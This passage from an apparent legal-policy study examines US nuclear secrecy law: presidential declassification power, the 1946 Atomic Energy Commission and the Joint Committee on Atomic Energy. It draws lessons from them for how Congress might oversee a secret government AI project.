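Other lawyers and officials have mostly agreed with Wellerstein. An American Bar Association fact check concluded that a president cannot declassify nuclear secrets alone and must by law consult the agencies. A June 2023 Reuters story in Inquirer News, *Trump lacked power to declassify secret nuclear arms document, experts say*, quotes a former national security official who thought the statute "very clear" on this.

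The argument for the President rests on the Constitution, which makes him commander in chief. Its supporters usually cite *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), in which the Supreme Court refused to let a civil service board second-guess the Navy's denial of a security clearance. The Court said that the President's authority over access to national security information comes from the Constitution and needs no grant from Congress. On this view, section 142 can organise the work of the departments but cannot stop the President from disclosing a fact when he thinks the country's defence requires it. A president might need to tell an enemy what a weapon can do in order to deter an attack, and might not have time for two departments to agree. In *Don't dismiss Trump's assertion of presidential power to declassify information*, Sokolski and Schmitt (2022) thought the claimed power deserved to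 be taken seriously.

*Egan* is weaker support for a presidential power to override the statute than it looks. *Myths of Presidential Impunity*, a blog post on Outside the Beltway, argues that Restricted Data is secret because of a statute, so a ruling about the President's own authority to classify does not settle who can release it. The Court also left room for Congress, saying that judges are reluctant to interfere in military affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", and Congress arguably did so in section 142.

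Courts would probably start from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 steel seizure case. In an influential opinion, Justice Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress. He then wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot limit. The deterrence example might meet that test. Taking a bomb design home, or publishing one to win an argument, seems much less likely to meet it. The statute probably binds presidents in ordinary circumstances, but it is somewhat uncertain whether it does in emergencies.

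Presidents have a somewhat better claim over Formerly Restricted Data. Section 142 describes this information as "defense information", and the tie-breaking clause mentions only Restricted Data. A president's lawyers could argue that Congress had returned the information to the ordinary classification system, which the President controls. The experts in the Reuters story said he cannot release it alone. Part 1045 of the department's regulations supports them, because it requires both departments to agree before any of it is released. But a regulation is weaker authority against a president than a statute.

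No court has decided whether a president can release either kind of information alone. The closest rulings concern ordinary classified information. *Could Donald Trump declassify documents with just a thought?* (Jacobson, 2022) describes cases from Trump's first term in which courts held that a tweet or news release from the President did not declassify anything unless the agencies followed up on it. The 2023 indictment of Trump over documents kept in Florida included one marked Formerly Restricted Data, so the court might have decided the question. The trial judge dismissed the case in July 2024 because she found the special counsel's appointment unlawful, and prosecutors later dropped the part of their appeal that concerned Trump.

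Even a favourable ruling might be hard to enforce. Wellerstein raised the possibility that Congress cannot constitutionally punish a president for releasing Restricted Data. The Supreme Court made that more likely in July 2024, when it held in *Trump v. United States* that former presidents have at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for their official acts. A president who released a nuclear secret while in office might therefore break the law without facing a criminal penalty. Officials who helped would not have that immunity, though the President could pardon them.

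### Withholding, and the rules below the statute

Withholding information is legally much easier than releasing it. A president who wants to keep Restricted Data secret usually needs only to have the Energy Department decline to release it, and no clause in section 142 lets Congress or the public force a decision. But a president cannot turn a new subject into Restricted Data by signing an order, because Congress fixed the subject matter in the Act. Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored the 1946 Act, said that the Commission could reduce the scope of the crime but could not enlarge it.

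Presidents can also try to change the regulations. In April 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to put expiry dates on regulations it had issued under several energy laws, including the Atomic Energy Act. The department responded in May 2026 with a rule under which part 1045 would have expired after five years unless the Secretary extended it. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) states that the President's directive was by itself a sufficient reason for the rule, but also gives the department's own reasons.

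The department withdrew the rule on 9 July 2026 after critical comments from the public. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a law firm's note, pointed out that an identical proposal was still pending. If part 1045 expired, section 142 would stay in force and no secrets would be released, but the public would lose the rule against classifying in cases of doubt, the ban on using classification to hide crimes, and the limit on who can classify private work.

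### The size of the stockpile

The number of warheads in the American stockpile shows how much discretion officials have under the statute. The government treated it as secret from the beginning. In 1945 a committee advising the Manhattan Project listed it among the facts to withhold until the threat of atomic war had really diminished, and in 1950 the Commission included stockpiles in the weapons information it meant to keep secret. The number is now Formerly Restricted Data, so the Energy and Defense Departments must agree before anyone publishes it.

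On 3 May 2010, during a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Obama administration announced that the US stockpile had held 5,113 warheads in September 2009. It also published the yearly totals back to 1962, including a peak of 31,255 in 1967. It released further totals over the following years, and the first Trump administration initially did the same, reporting 3,822 warheads for September 2017.

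The releases stopped in April 2019, when the Energy Department told the Federation of American Scientists, which had requested the 2018 figure, that the government could not declassify it "at this time". The government also refused a request for the 2019 figure. In October 2021 the Biden administration published the figures for 2018 (3,785), 2019 (3,805) and 2020 (3,750). It released nothing more until July 2024, when it published a total of 3,748 for September 2023 and the figures for the previous two years.

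Under part 1045, the two departments may release such a figure if publishing it poses no "undue risk" to the common defense and security. The two figures the Trump administration withheld were each within one percent of the figure it had already published for 2017, so it is hard to see what new military risk they would have created. Officials might have had other reasons, such as keeping the figures to trade in arms talks with Russia or avoiding publishing a small rise. Part 1045 allows officials to consider foreign relations, so a refusal on those grounds could have been lawful. But the government gave no public reason, and neither the statute nor the regulations required one.

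The decision thus followed the policy of whoever was in office, much as it would have under an executive order. The President appoints and can dismiss the heads of both departments, so requiring them to agree is a weak check on a president who cares about the outcome. The Joint Committee, which once had a say in some classification decisions, had been gone for more than forty years when the releases stopped in 2019. The rule is a better check on a president who acts hastily or in secret, because officials in two departments have to take part and can object. It would also stop either department from publishing the number against the other's wishes, unless the President sided with the department that wanted to publish.

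## Civilian control through the Atomic Energy Commission

In 1946, after ten months of argument over who should control the atomic bomb, Congress gave five commissioners the power to release nuclear secrets. It set fixed terms for them and listed the grounds on which a president could remove them. The commissioners were the first officials to hold this power, and they had more protection from the President than the two secretaries who control the stockpile figure today.

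### The War Department's bill

On 3 October 1945, two months after Hiroshima, Truman asked Congress to pass a bill that the War Department had drafted. The May-Johnson bill, sponsored by Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson, would have created a commission with control over all nuclear materials, plants and technical information, and a full-time administrator and deputy to run it. The drafters expected civilians to hold those two posts, but military officers could fill them in some circumstances, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant told a House committee that the commission needed such sweeping powers (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*).

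May, who chaired that committee, allowed one day of hearings. Szilard and other Manhattan Project scientists protested and won a second day. Szilard used it to present a petition from scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge, who complained that the commission and its administrator would answer to no one, not even the President. Because the commission would also write the security rules, they added, it could hide decisions that critics might want to challenge. This is the danger of executive capture, except that the commission's own officials would have been in a position to misuse the project.

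The White House soon turned against the bill. The museum credits the scientists' testimony, the public outcry and an analysis by Truman's assistant John Snyder, who thought the bill did too little for peaceful research. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 study that draws on the Atomic Energy Commission's official history, instead emphasises the administration's fear that the bill gave the military too much power at the expense of the President's authority. The White House particularly disliked the administrator's broad powers and the severe limits on the President's power to remove him or the commissioners. Truman privately withdrew his endorsement shortly after May's committee approved the bill in November. The accounts are compatible, but the second suggests that Truman was partly protecting his own control over the agency.

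### McMahon's bill

Brien McMahon was a first-term senator, but he had persuaded the Senate to create a special committee on atomic energy and had become its chairman. He introduced his own bill, S. 1717, on 20 December 1945. It called for a commission of civilians whom the President could remove. In a letter to McMahon the following February, Truman (1946) urged Congress to pass sound legislation "with utmost speed".

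Groves opposed the bill. His objections, according to Atomic Archive, included weak security provisions, too small a role for the military and a requirement that commissioners work full time. He thought part-time posts would attract more eminent people. The senators addressed some of the military's concerns by adding a liaison committee of Army and Navy representatives, and McMahon's committee then approved the bill unanimously.

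The Senate passed the McMahon bill on 1 June 1946. In the House, supporters of the May-Johnson approach tried and failed to send it back to the Military Affairs Committee on 20 July. The House then passed it by 256 votes to 79, according to the Congressional Research Service. The House version put one military representative on the commission itself, but Time magazine reported that the House conceded this point in negotiations with the Senate. Both houses approved the final text on 26 July, the House by voice vote and the Senate without debate, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

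Much of the House debate was about patents, private enterprise and whether civilians could keep secrets. Representative Clare Boothe Luce said many of her colleagues disliked the "vast dictatorial domestic powers" the bill gave to five people, but feared for national security without the bill.

### Civilian, but how independent?

Truman used "civilian control" to mean that people outside the armed forces would run the programme, not that it would be independent of the President. At a press conference in March 1946, he complained that neither the public nor Congress clearly understood the term (Truman Library, 1946). He said that the armed forces had an important part to play and should be consulted, but that it was a mistake to believe "only the military can guard the national security".

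The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave President Truman civilian management, but it also gave the commissioners some independence he had not asked for. The President appointed the five commissioners with the Senate's consent and chose one of them as chairman. Three members made a quorum. All the first terms ended in August 1948. After that, each commissioner was to serve five years, with one term ending each year. The President could remove a commissioner "for inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

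That clause does not explicitly limit removal to these grounds. But Congress had used the same words for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices business practices, and in 1935 the Supreme Court had ruled in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* that they stopped a president from dismissing a commissioner for any other reason. Truman had therefore accepted a limit like the one his White House had resisted the previous autumn, but he kept control of the chief administrator, now called the general manager. The President appointed the manager with the Senate's consent, the Act set no limits on removal, and the commissioners could only make recommendations.

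The limit on removing commissioners probably would not have survived a challenge even then. The Court had upheld the FTC's protection because it thought the agency mainly made rules and judged cases, and exercised no executive power. The Atomic Energy Commission, which manufactured atomic bombs, is hard to describe that way. No president seems to have tested the limit by dismissing one of its commissioners.

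The armed forces had several ways to influence the Commission. A military officer had to head its Division of Military Application. The Secretaries of War and Navy chose the members of the Military Liaison Committee, which had a right to full information on any matter it considered military, including the control of weapons information. If the committee objected to something the Commission did or failed to do, either Secretary could take the dispute to the President, whose decision was final.

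The Act divided the main decisions like this:

| Decision | Who made it | The President's part |
|---|---|---|
| Which nuclear information to publish | The Commission | None, unless the Secretary of War or Navy appealed a decision about military matters |
| How much fissionable material (plutonium and enriched uranium) to produce | The President | Set the amount at least once a year |
| Whether to build bombs | The President and the Commission | Had to give express consent at least once a year |
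| Who held the finished bombs | The Commission, at first | Could order it to hand them to the armed forces |
| Whether to prosecute someone for disclosing Restricted Data | The Attorney General | Appointed the Attorney General and could dismiss him |

The commissioners had the least independence over weapons, and more over information and private research. A president who wanted more bombs, or wanted the Army to hold them, could order it. The Act thus left the most dangerous decisions with the President, which matters to anyone who wants a similar commission to stop a president from misusing a secret project.

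### Government ownership

The Commission also owned most of the things it controlled. The Act required Truman to give it the government's atomic weapons, factories, fissionable material, technical drawings and data. It made the Commission the owner of any fissionable material later produced in the country, with compensation for private producers. The Commission also had to own every plant that could make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could run those plants under contract, but they had to accept frequent inspections and the Commission's security rules. Researchers could borrow fissionable material in quantities too small for a weapon.

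These rules also applied to people outside the government's programme. Nobody could make an atomic weapon without the Commission's permission, and nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material. A private inventor who made a discovery useful for either purpose had to describe it to the Commission, unless a patent application already did so. Congress thus gave officials extensive power over private research in 1946 through property and patent law, in addition to the power that came from secrecy.

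One clause of the Act required the Commission to support outside research but barred it from using its contracts to stop researchers from sharing scientific information, except where the law already prohibited disclosure. Officials therefore could not make funding conditional on more secrecy than Congress had authorised. An AI secrecy statute could include the same restriction without also requiring government ownership.

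The Senate also had power over the Commission. When the first terms were about to expire in 1948, Truman nominated the sitting commissioners for new terms of one to five years. Republican leaders, who controlled the Senate, would not let it consider the nominations. Congress instead passed a bill extending all five terms by two years, so that the winner of that November's presidential election could fill every seat in 1950. Truman said the bill surrounded the programme with "an aura of uncertainty and of partisan politics", but he signed it because otherwise he could have made only temporary appointments. Fixed terms protected commissioners from the President for a few years, but reappointment required both a presidential nomination and Senate confirmation.

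### One agency to promote and to regulate

From the beginning, the Act required the Commission both to encourage the use of atomic energy and to set safety standards for it, a conflict that eventually ended the Commission. The conflict mattered little while the government owned all the large reactors, but in 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies, which needed licences from the Commission. Strict safety rules could now delay a power plant or make it more expensive, and the Commission wanted the plants to succeed. During the 1960s critics increasingly accused it of being lax about radiation limits, reactor safety and the choice of sites.

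Secrecy could worsen the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict between promoting reactors and regulating them. Because Restricted Data covered nuclear power as well as weapons, the commission could also decide how much outsiders learned about the reactors it promoted. The commissioners' protection from removal did not solve this, because the pressure to regulate leniently came from the agency's own mission. An agency that both built a government's AI systems and certified them as safe would face the same pressure.

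In 1974 Congress abolished the Commission and divided its work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing and safety of civilian plants. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and weapons, along with the power to decide which nuclear information could be removed from the Restricted Data category. It had a single head instead of five commissioners. It lasted less than three years, until Congress created the Energy Department in 1977 and moved the administration's functions there. A note in the U.S. Code records the administration's termination.

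Since then the power to release nuclear secrets has belonged to the Secretary of Energy, a cabinet member whom the President can dismiss at any time. Congress broke up the Commission mainly because of reactor safety and energy policy, so the loss of independent control over secrecy looks like a side effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the multi-member form, and FindLaw's copy of its statute still lists the old grounds for removing a commissioner, but it did not inherit the general power to declassify Restricted Data.

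The Act now contains little of its original structure. Sections 21, 22, 26 and 27 of the U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* provided for the Commission, its members, its civilian advisory committee and the Military Liaison Committee. By July 2024 Congress had repealed all four. It had also repealed section 52, which made the government the owner of all fissionable material, after deciding in 1964 to let private companies own it. The secrecy provisions have outlasted the agency and the ownership system that Congress designed around them.

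### Could Congress create such a commission now?

Congress could create another five-member commission, but it probably could not protect the members from dismissal. In March 2025 Trump fired two members of the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying that keeping them was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. He cited none of the statute's grounds for removal. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor* and struck down the protection for FTC members, which uses the same words as the 1946 Act.

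The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one President. In its view, officials who exercise that power act on the President's behalf, and voters can hold the President responsible for them only if the President can dismiss them. The majority found that the FTC exercises executive power because it makes binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases against them and takes them to court. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution has no clause about removal and that Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

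An AI commission modeled on the 1946 Act would do much of what the FTC does. If it could declare a company's research secret, license its work or ask a court to stop a publication, the President could almost certainly remove its members at will, whatever terms the statute gave them. The President's claim to that power would be even stronger if the commission ran an AI project for the armed forces.

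The Court's official summary of the decision also includes the criticism that independent agencies' freedom from the President often brings "increased subservience to congressional direction". Supporters of the 1946 arrangement would call that an advantage, because they wanted Congress to watch the Commission closely through the Joint Committee. The disagreement is about whom powerful officials should answer to, and the Court has now settled the question of their removal in the President's favour.

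The ruling has limits. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protections for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its distinct history. A new AI agency could hardly claim one like it. The Court also declined to define the outer bounds of executive power and cited an earlier case that distinguished suing people from gathering information to help Congress legislate. Congress might therefore still be able to protect the members of a body that only inspected a secret AI project and reported what it found, but not if the body also decided what private researchers could publish.

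Congress could try to replace protection from removal with voting rules. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum, so that the Senate could stop a commission from acting by refusing to confirm nominees. Congress could also require more than a bare majority, so that an agency with seats for both parties would need a vote from the minority. But a president could dismiss the minority's members, and the rule would then work only if Congress based the required number of votes on all the seats, including empty ones.

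The effect of those rules also depends on what happens when the commission cannot act. Restricted Data is secret until officials release it, so a deadlocked commission would leave it secret. If private AI research stayed open until a commission voted to restrict it, deadlock would protect researchers from new restrictions. Information about the government's own project would probably start out secret, so a voting rule would not help expose abuses there.

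Congress would also find it hard to correct a mistake. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority in *Slaughter*, pointed out that a president would probably veto a bill that took power away from agencies now under presidential control. If Congress gave a commission broad power over AI research and then regretted it, taking that power back might require a two-thirds vote in both houses.

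## The Joint Committee's powers and which of them Congress could enact today

The 1946 Act also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, an overseer that the president could not dismiss. This mattered because a commission is a weak check on a president who can dismiss its members at will. Congress could give most of the Joint Committee's powers to a new committee today. The main exception is the legislative veto, which let Congress block some executive actions without passing a law. The Supreme Court held such vetoes unconstitutional in 1983.

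The Act described the committee only briefly. It had nine members from each house, of whom no more than five could belong to the same party. The Speaker appointed the representatives, and the President pro tempore of the Senate appointed the senators. A majority of the eighteen decided every question, even if most of the members from one house disagreed. Members did not have to give up other committee seats to join, so turnover was low.

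The Congressional Research Service's 2004 study of the committee cites a suggestion by the scholars Green and Rosenthal, who published a book about the committee in 1961, that the arrangement may have had a wartime model. During the war, the government hid the Manhattan Project's money in the budgets of several agencies. The four chairmen of the House and Senate appropriations and military affairs committees approved the spending and learned some of the project's secrets. They kept those secrets, which may have persuaded the drafters of the 1946 Act that a small group from both houses could do the same in peacetime.

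### The right to be informed

Section 15(b) of the Act required the Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" about its activities. "Currently" was the most important word, because it meant the committee should hear about decisions while it could still influence them. According to the Act's statement of purpose, Congress wanted this information so that it could pass further laws when the subject needed them (reprinted in Udell 1976, *Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and Amendments*).

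In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's work on atomic energy. It also required every other agency to provide any information the committee requested about that agency's atomic work. The committee's report on the 1954 law said the Defense Department had to disclose pending matters as well as finished ones.

The department read the duty more narrowly. James Ramey, who directed the committee's staff, wrote in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, around 1960, that the department's procedures covered only "significant" matters, and only after it had taken final action. Ramey was defending the committee's position, but his complaint is specific and plausible. Such procedures let a department leave out matters it would rather not discuss by judging them insignificant, and Congress can protest the rest only after the decisions are final.

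Executive privilege, a president's claim that he may keep internal advice from Congress, is the usual defence against such demands. Green and Rosenthal thought the committee had made the privilege "almost meaningless" in its own field. Putting the Commission's duty to inform the committee in a statute helped. A 1975 memorandum by Herbert Jasper of the Congressional Research Service suggested that the Commission might have ignored the same words had they appeared only in a congressional resolution.

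Congress could enact this duty again, and it never repealed the original. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-110* (1977), which abolished the Joint Committee, gave the committee's rights to whichever House and Senate committees had jurisdiction over each subject. Under the U.S. Code's *Information and assistance to Congressional committees*, which is still in force, the Secretary of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must keep those committees fully and currently informed of their activities. The Defense and State Departments have the same duty for the national security side of nuclear technology, and any agency must answer a committee's request for information about its nuclear work.

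Congress still has the right to be informed almost fifty years after the Joint Committee was abolished, but several committees now share it. The section of the Act that establishes this right sets no penalty for officials who fail to inform them. A committee that suspects an agency is hiding something can issue subpoenas or hold up funding, but it first needs a reason to be suspicious. Congress could copy the duty to inform word for word into an AI secrecy statute, but the new statute would have the same weakness.

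### Exclusive jurisdiction over bills

Under the Act, the Joint Committee received "all bills, resolutions, and other matters" relating primarily to the Commission or to atomic energy. It was the only permanent joint committee in modern times that could report bills, or send them to the House and Senate for a vote. Other joint committees could only study a subject and make recommendations.

The committee's senior members usually introduced a bill at the administration's request. After hearings, the committee wrote a new version and sent it to both houses with identical reports. Since both houses started from the same text, they rarely disagreed. The Congressional Research Service counted only four annual bills for the Commission that needed a conference committee, the temporary body that settles differences between the two houses. All four were for years between 1958 and 1963, and the negotiators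 all came from the Joint Committee.

The rest of Congress had little information with which to judge these bills. Other committees generally had no access to Restricted Data, and even a senior member of the Senate Armed Services Committee had to join the Joint Committee to learn how many atomic weapons the country had. Under the 1946 Act, members had to report to their own houses only "from time to time". In December 1974 Congress required them to report every year. The Atomic Energy Commission did not object, but commented that public hearings and the information it gave the committee already "amply served" the purpose of the requirement.

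Congress could restore exclusive jurisdiction without the president's approval, because each house decides under its own rules where to send bills. For the same reason, either house could later reverse the change. In October 1974 the House assigned the review of non-military nuclear energy to one of its own committees, without needing the consent of the Senate or the president. Putting exclusive jurisdiction in a statute would not prevent this, because each house has a constitutional right to change its rules at any time. The U.S. Code recognizes this right in its procedures for reviewing nuclear agreements.

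### Money and appointments

Congress normally funds an agency in two steps. An authorisation act permits a programme and may limit its cost, and an appropriation act then provides the money. The 1946 Act authorised the Commission's spending permanently, so the Joint Committee had no regular occasion to review it. In 1954 Congress began to require specific authorisation for new construction and land purchases. *Public Law 85-79* (1957) broadened the requirement, and Congress extended it to all the Commission's activities in 1963.

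The committee wrote an authorisation bill every year from 1955 until 1977. It heard testimony in public and closed sessions, and from 1957 it used the bills to start projects that the executive branch opposed. The annual authorisation requirement made the duty to inform the committee more effective, because officials who wanted money for the following year had a reason to answer its questions.

Congress could apply the same rule to a secret AI project. The president cannot lawfully spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and the Supreme Court has never cast doubt on annual authorisation. But Congress often appropriates money for programmes whose authorisation has lapsed, so an AI oversight committee would need the appropriations committees' cooperation to enforce the rule.

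The Joint Committee had that cooperation only in the Senate. From 1951, Senate rules let up to three senators from the Joint Committee sit with the Appropriations Committee when it considered the atomic budget. The House refused a similar arrangement for the Joint Committee's House members, and observers reported that House appropriators regarded the Joint Committee as an "irresponsible newcomer". Either house could adopt the Senate's arrangement today by changing its rules.

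The committee's senators also held the confirmation hearings for the president's nominees to the Commission. They used the hearings to extract promises, and they approved John McCone as chairman only after he assured them that he shared their view of how to run the agency. The Senate could give an AI committee's senators the same role under its own rules. Nominees' promises would be less reliable, though, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* a president could probably dismiss a commissioner for keeping them.

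### Staff and the committee's own secrets

The Act let the committee hire as many experts, consultants and clerks as it thought necessary and set their pay. A general law of the same year limited most committees to four professional and six clerical employees. The Joint Committee averaged about twenty staff over its life, organised loosely into military, civilian and legal groups. Senior members of both parties from each house had to approve professional appointments. The committee also had panels of outside advisers, including one on reactor products on which the physicist John Wheeler served.

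The committee had its own staff and could also use the employees, facilities and information of the agencies it oversaw. This gave it technical knowledge but made it rely on people whose careers depended on those agencies. The 1977 law preserves this power for the committees that took over the subject, provided that they reimburse the agencies and get approval from their house's administrative committee. Congress could fund a similar staff for an AI committee at any time. Recruiting people who understand frontier AI might be harder, since the companies building it want to hire them too.

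In 1954 Congress also let the committee "classify information originating within the committee" by the standards executive officials used. The Congressional Research Service regards this as a source of the committee's power over other members of Congress, since it could keep its own papers from other committees. The power was much less useful against the executive branch, because it did not let the committee release the secrets of the Commission or the Defense Department. In 1959, when the committee wanted to publish a Defense Department report on fallout from weapons tests, it had to persuade the department to declassify the report.

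Congress could probably give a new committee the same authority over its own documents. It would do more to limit executive capture by giving the committee a procedure, which the 1954 Act lacks, for making information public when officials refuse to.

### An agreement with Britain in 1958

The committee's last major power came from report-and-wait rules, which require officials to submit a proposed action to Congress and let a set time pass before it takes effect. Congress first imposed such a rule on the Commission in 1951. The Commission could not exchange Restricted Data with another country until the proposal had been before the Joint Committee for thirty days while Congress was in session. Congress later applied similar rules to some classification decisions, long-term electricity contracts and certain payments to contractors.

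The Congressional Research Service calls these rules legislative vetoes, but a waiting period alone gives Congress only time to object or to pass a law. A 1958 amendment on military agreements gave Congress a stronger power. A Joint Committee on Atomic Energy hearing on a later agreement with France describes the procedure. The president had to send a proposed agreement to Congress, which referred it to the committee. Congress could block the agreement by passing a concurrent resolution against it within sixty days. Such a resolution needs a majority in each house and does not go to the president, so he could not veto it.

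Britain was the first to use the amendment, which Congress had passed so that the United States could share more of its weapons knowledge with close allies. On 3 July 1958, the day after the amendment became law, the two governments signed an agreement on the military uses of atomic energy. The Defense Secretary and the Commission's acting chairman jointly recommended it that day. Eisenhower (1958) replied to their letter and recorded his approval in *Memorandum Concerning Proposed Agreement With the United Kingdom*. He then sent the agreement and these papers to both houses.

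Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told the House of Commons that the agreement could not take effect until it had been before Congress for thirty sitting days (Hansard, *United Kingdom and USA Atomic Energy*). The usual wait was sixty days, but it was evidently shorter for this first agreement. When a member asked why Britain would still have to make its own warheads, Macmillan answered that the Act did not allow the United States to transfer complete weapons, and that any agreement had to conform to it (Hansard). The agreement took effect on 4 August (UK Parliament, *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain*, 1958).

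An amendment signed in May 1959 lay before Congress for the full sixty days, according to Hansard's *Atomic Energy Anglo American Agreement*, and Hansard (1959) reports that it took effect on 20 July. Belgium's agreement followed the same route in 1962. President Kennedy sent it to Congress twelve days after it was signed, and a subcommittee questioned officials from the State Department, the Defense Department and the Commission in a closed session, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation*.

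The waiting period was effective because the U.S. Code bars the United States from exchanging Restricted Data with other countries except as the Act authorises. An official who skipped the procedure would therefore have no legal authority to share the data. If Congress required officials to wait before releasing an AI model to an ally but left the release otherwise lawful, they could more easily argue that the rule was only a courtesy.

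Officials could still try to keep an arrangement outside the procedure. Ramey asked whether the government's agreements to store American weapons in other NATO countries bypassed the sixty-day review. A legal memorandum of January 1960, filed with Ramey's paper, discusses a proposal to mount American atomic weapons on British aircraft. The Defense Department's lawyers argued that the Act's ban on "transfer" did not cover this, and that if it did, the president could still order it in the face of hostilities under his constitutional powers.

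The memorandum disagreed, relying on Justice Jackson's reasoning in the steel seizure case about presidents who defy Congress. Congress had given Britain a way to arm its aircraft, by building its own weapons with American help, and the proposal ignored it. Even so, the memorandum concluded that the case was not clear-cut. Whether a report-and-wait rule applies can depend on how officials define the action it covers, and Congress may learn their definition only after they have acted.

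### What *Chadha* ended

*INS v. Chadha* was an immigration case. Jagdish Chadha, a student born in Kenya, had overstayed his American visa, and an immigration judge allowed him to remain. A statute let either house of Congress overturn such decisions, and the House of Representatives passed a resolution overturning this one. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled for Chadha, seven to two.

The majority reasoned that the House had legislated, because it had changed the legal rights of someone outside Congress. Under the Constitution, Congress can legislate only by passing the same measure in both houses and sending it to the president, who can sign or veto it. A one-house resolution skips the other house and the president. A concurrent resolution, the kind in the 1958 amendment, passes both houses but still skips the president.

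In dissent, Justice White argued that Congress needed the veto to hand broad powers to the executive safely. Without it, he thought, Congress would have to write impossibly detailed laws, or write general ones and give up control over how officials used them. His argument fits secret programmes well, because Congress can seldom foresee the decisions they will require. The majority answered that a procedure may be convenient and still unconstitutional. It added that Congress had other lawful means of control, including time limits on authorisations and formal reporting requirements.

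By the same reasoning, a committee of Congress probably could not declare a company's research secret. The Joint Committee could classify information that originated within it, but a secrecy decision that bound outsiders would change their legal rights without a law. Congress would have to give that power to executive officials or exercise it through legislation.

Under a rule Congress adopted in 1985, both houses must pass a joint resolution to block a nuclear agreement, and the resolution goes to the president, as a bill does. A president who proposed the agreement will presumably veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house. If every member votes, opponents need 290 representatives and 67 senators, compared with 218 and 51 before the change.

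The two procedures compare as follows for an agreement to share nuclear weapons information with an ally:

| Stage | After the 1958 amendment | Under the current law |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The Commission, the Defense Department or both | The Energy Department, the Defense Department or both |
| President's part | Approves the agreement and finds that it serves the common defense and security | The same |
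| Committees | The Joint Committee | The foreign affairs and armed services committees of both houses |
| Wait | 60 days while Congress is in session | 60 days of "continuous session", which excludes recesses of more than three days |
| Blocking it | A majority of each house, with no presidential veto | A joint resolution that the president signs, or that two-thirds of each house pass over his veto |

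### The same agreement in 2024

The 1958 agreement with Britain is still in force, and its latest amendment shows the current procedure. President Biden sent the text to both houses on 29 July 2024 (Biden 2024, *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting an Amendment to the 1958 Agreement*). He enclosed his written approval and a joint memorandum from the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, and sent a classified addendum separately. He had also made the finding about defense and risk that the statute requires.

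The amendment removed the expiry date from the parts of the agreement that let the two countries transfer equipment and material. An expiry date forces a president to return to Congress to continue an arrangement. Now that the whole agreement is indefinite, Congress would have to pass a law on its own initiative to end those transfers.

Congress also has fewer rights to advance notice of military agreements than of civilian ones. For an ordinary civilian agreement, the president must consult the two foreign affairs committees for thirty days before the sixty-day wait begins, as the Congressional Research Service (2008) explains. Since 2008 the president has also had to keep those committees fully and currently informed about negotiations for peaceful nuclear cooperation. The U.S. Code exempts military agreements from both requirements. The Defense, Energy and State Departments must still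 inform Congress about military agreements under their general duty to keep it informed, but that duty sets no deadline.

### Substitutes for the veto

Congress can give itself more control by requiring its approval than by relying on a resolution of disapproval. The law on nuclear agreements already requires approval in one situation. If the president exempts a civilian agreement from one of the statute's usual conditions, such as a guarantee that the other country will not use American material for explosives, the agreement takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution in favour. Either house can therefore stop the agreement by not passing the resolution, and the president has nothing to veto.

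Requiring Congress to approve an agreement by law gives it more power than the 1958 veto did, because both houses had to act to block an agreement under that veto. The requirement is also clearly constitutional, because the agreement takes effect through an ordinary law. But it makes delay easy, and a single house could block something urgent for unrelated reasons. Congress might sensibly require approval for a few decisions, such as giving a secret AI system to a foreign government, and use waiting periods for more routine ones.

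Waiting periods on their own remain lawful. In 1985, after *Chadha*, Congress passed a resolution barring export licences under a nuclear agreement with China until the president had made certain certifications and thirty days of continuous session had then passed. If the president certified something false or foolish, Congress had those thirty days to pass a law. Even without a law, critics in Congress could use the wait to question and embarrass officials, though this works less well when the critics cannot speak publicly about what they know.

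The Congressional Research Service suggests that committees could regain something like the old veto through appropriations. Conditions in an appropriation act are legally binding. Appropriators also put instructions in the reports that accompany their bills, and an agency that ignores these may get less money the following year, even though they are not legally binding. By one estimate, the 2004 homeland security bill alone had about sixty additional reporting requirements.

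The president can veto an appropriation bill, but doing so risks leaving the programme without money. Spending conditions are therefore the best replacement for the legislative veto when a project needs new money every year. They give Congress less control over a single decision that costs little, such as showing a model's design to an ally or using a finished system in a new way.

### The same words for the intelligence committees

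In the 1970s the House and Senate each created an intelligence committee, using the same phrase, "fully and currently informed", in the founding measures. Yet the 9/11 Commission concluded that congressional oversight of intelligence was "dysfunctional". The Congressional Research Service asked whether the committees were properly using their right to be informed or whether the phrase no longer had the same force.

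The Joint Committee's early years suggest that a legal right to information never gave it much power by itself. Green and Rosenthal described the committee as relatively passive from 1947 to 1949, although it already had the full right to information about the Commission. It became assertive only in late 1949. By the late 1950s it was taking part in decisions that the executive considered its own, partly because its members demanded information while matters were still pending.

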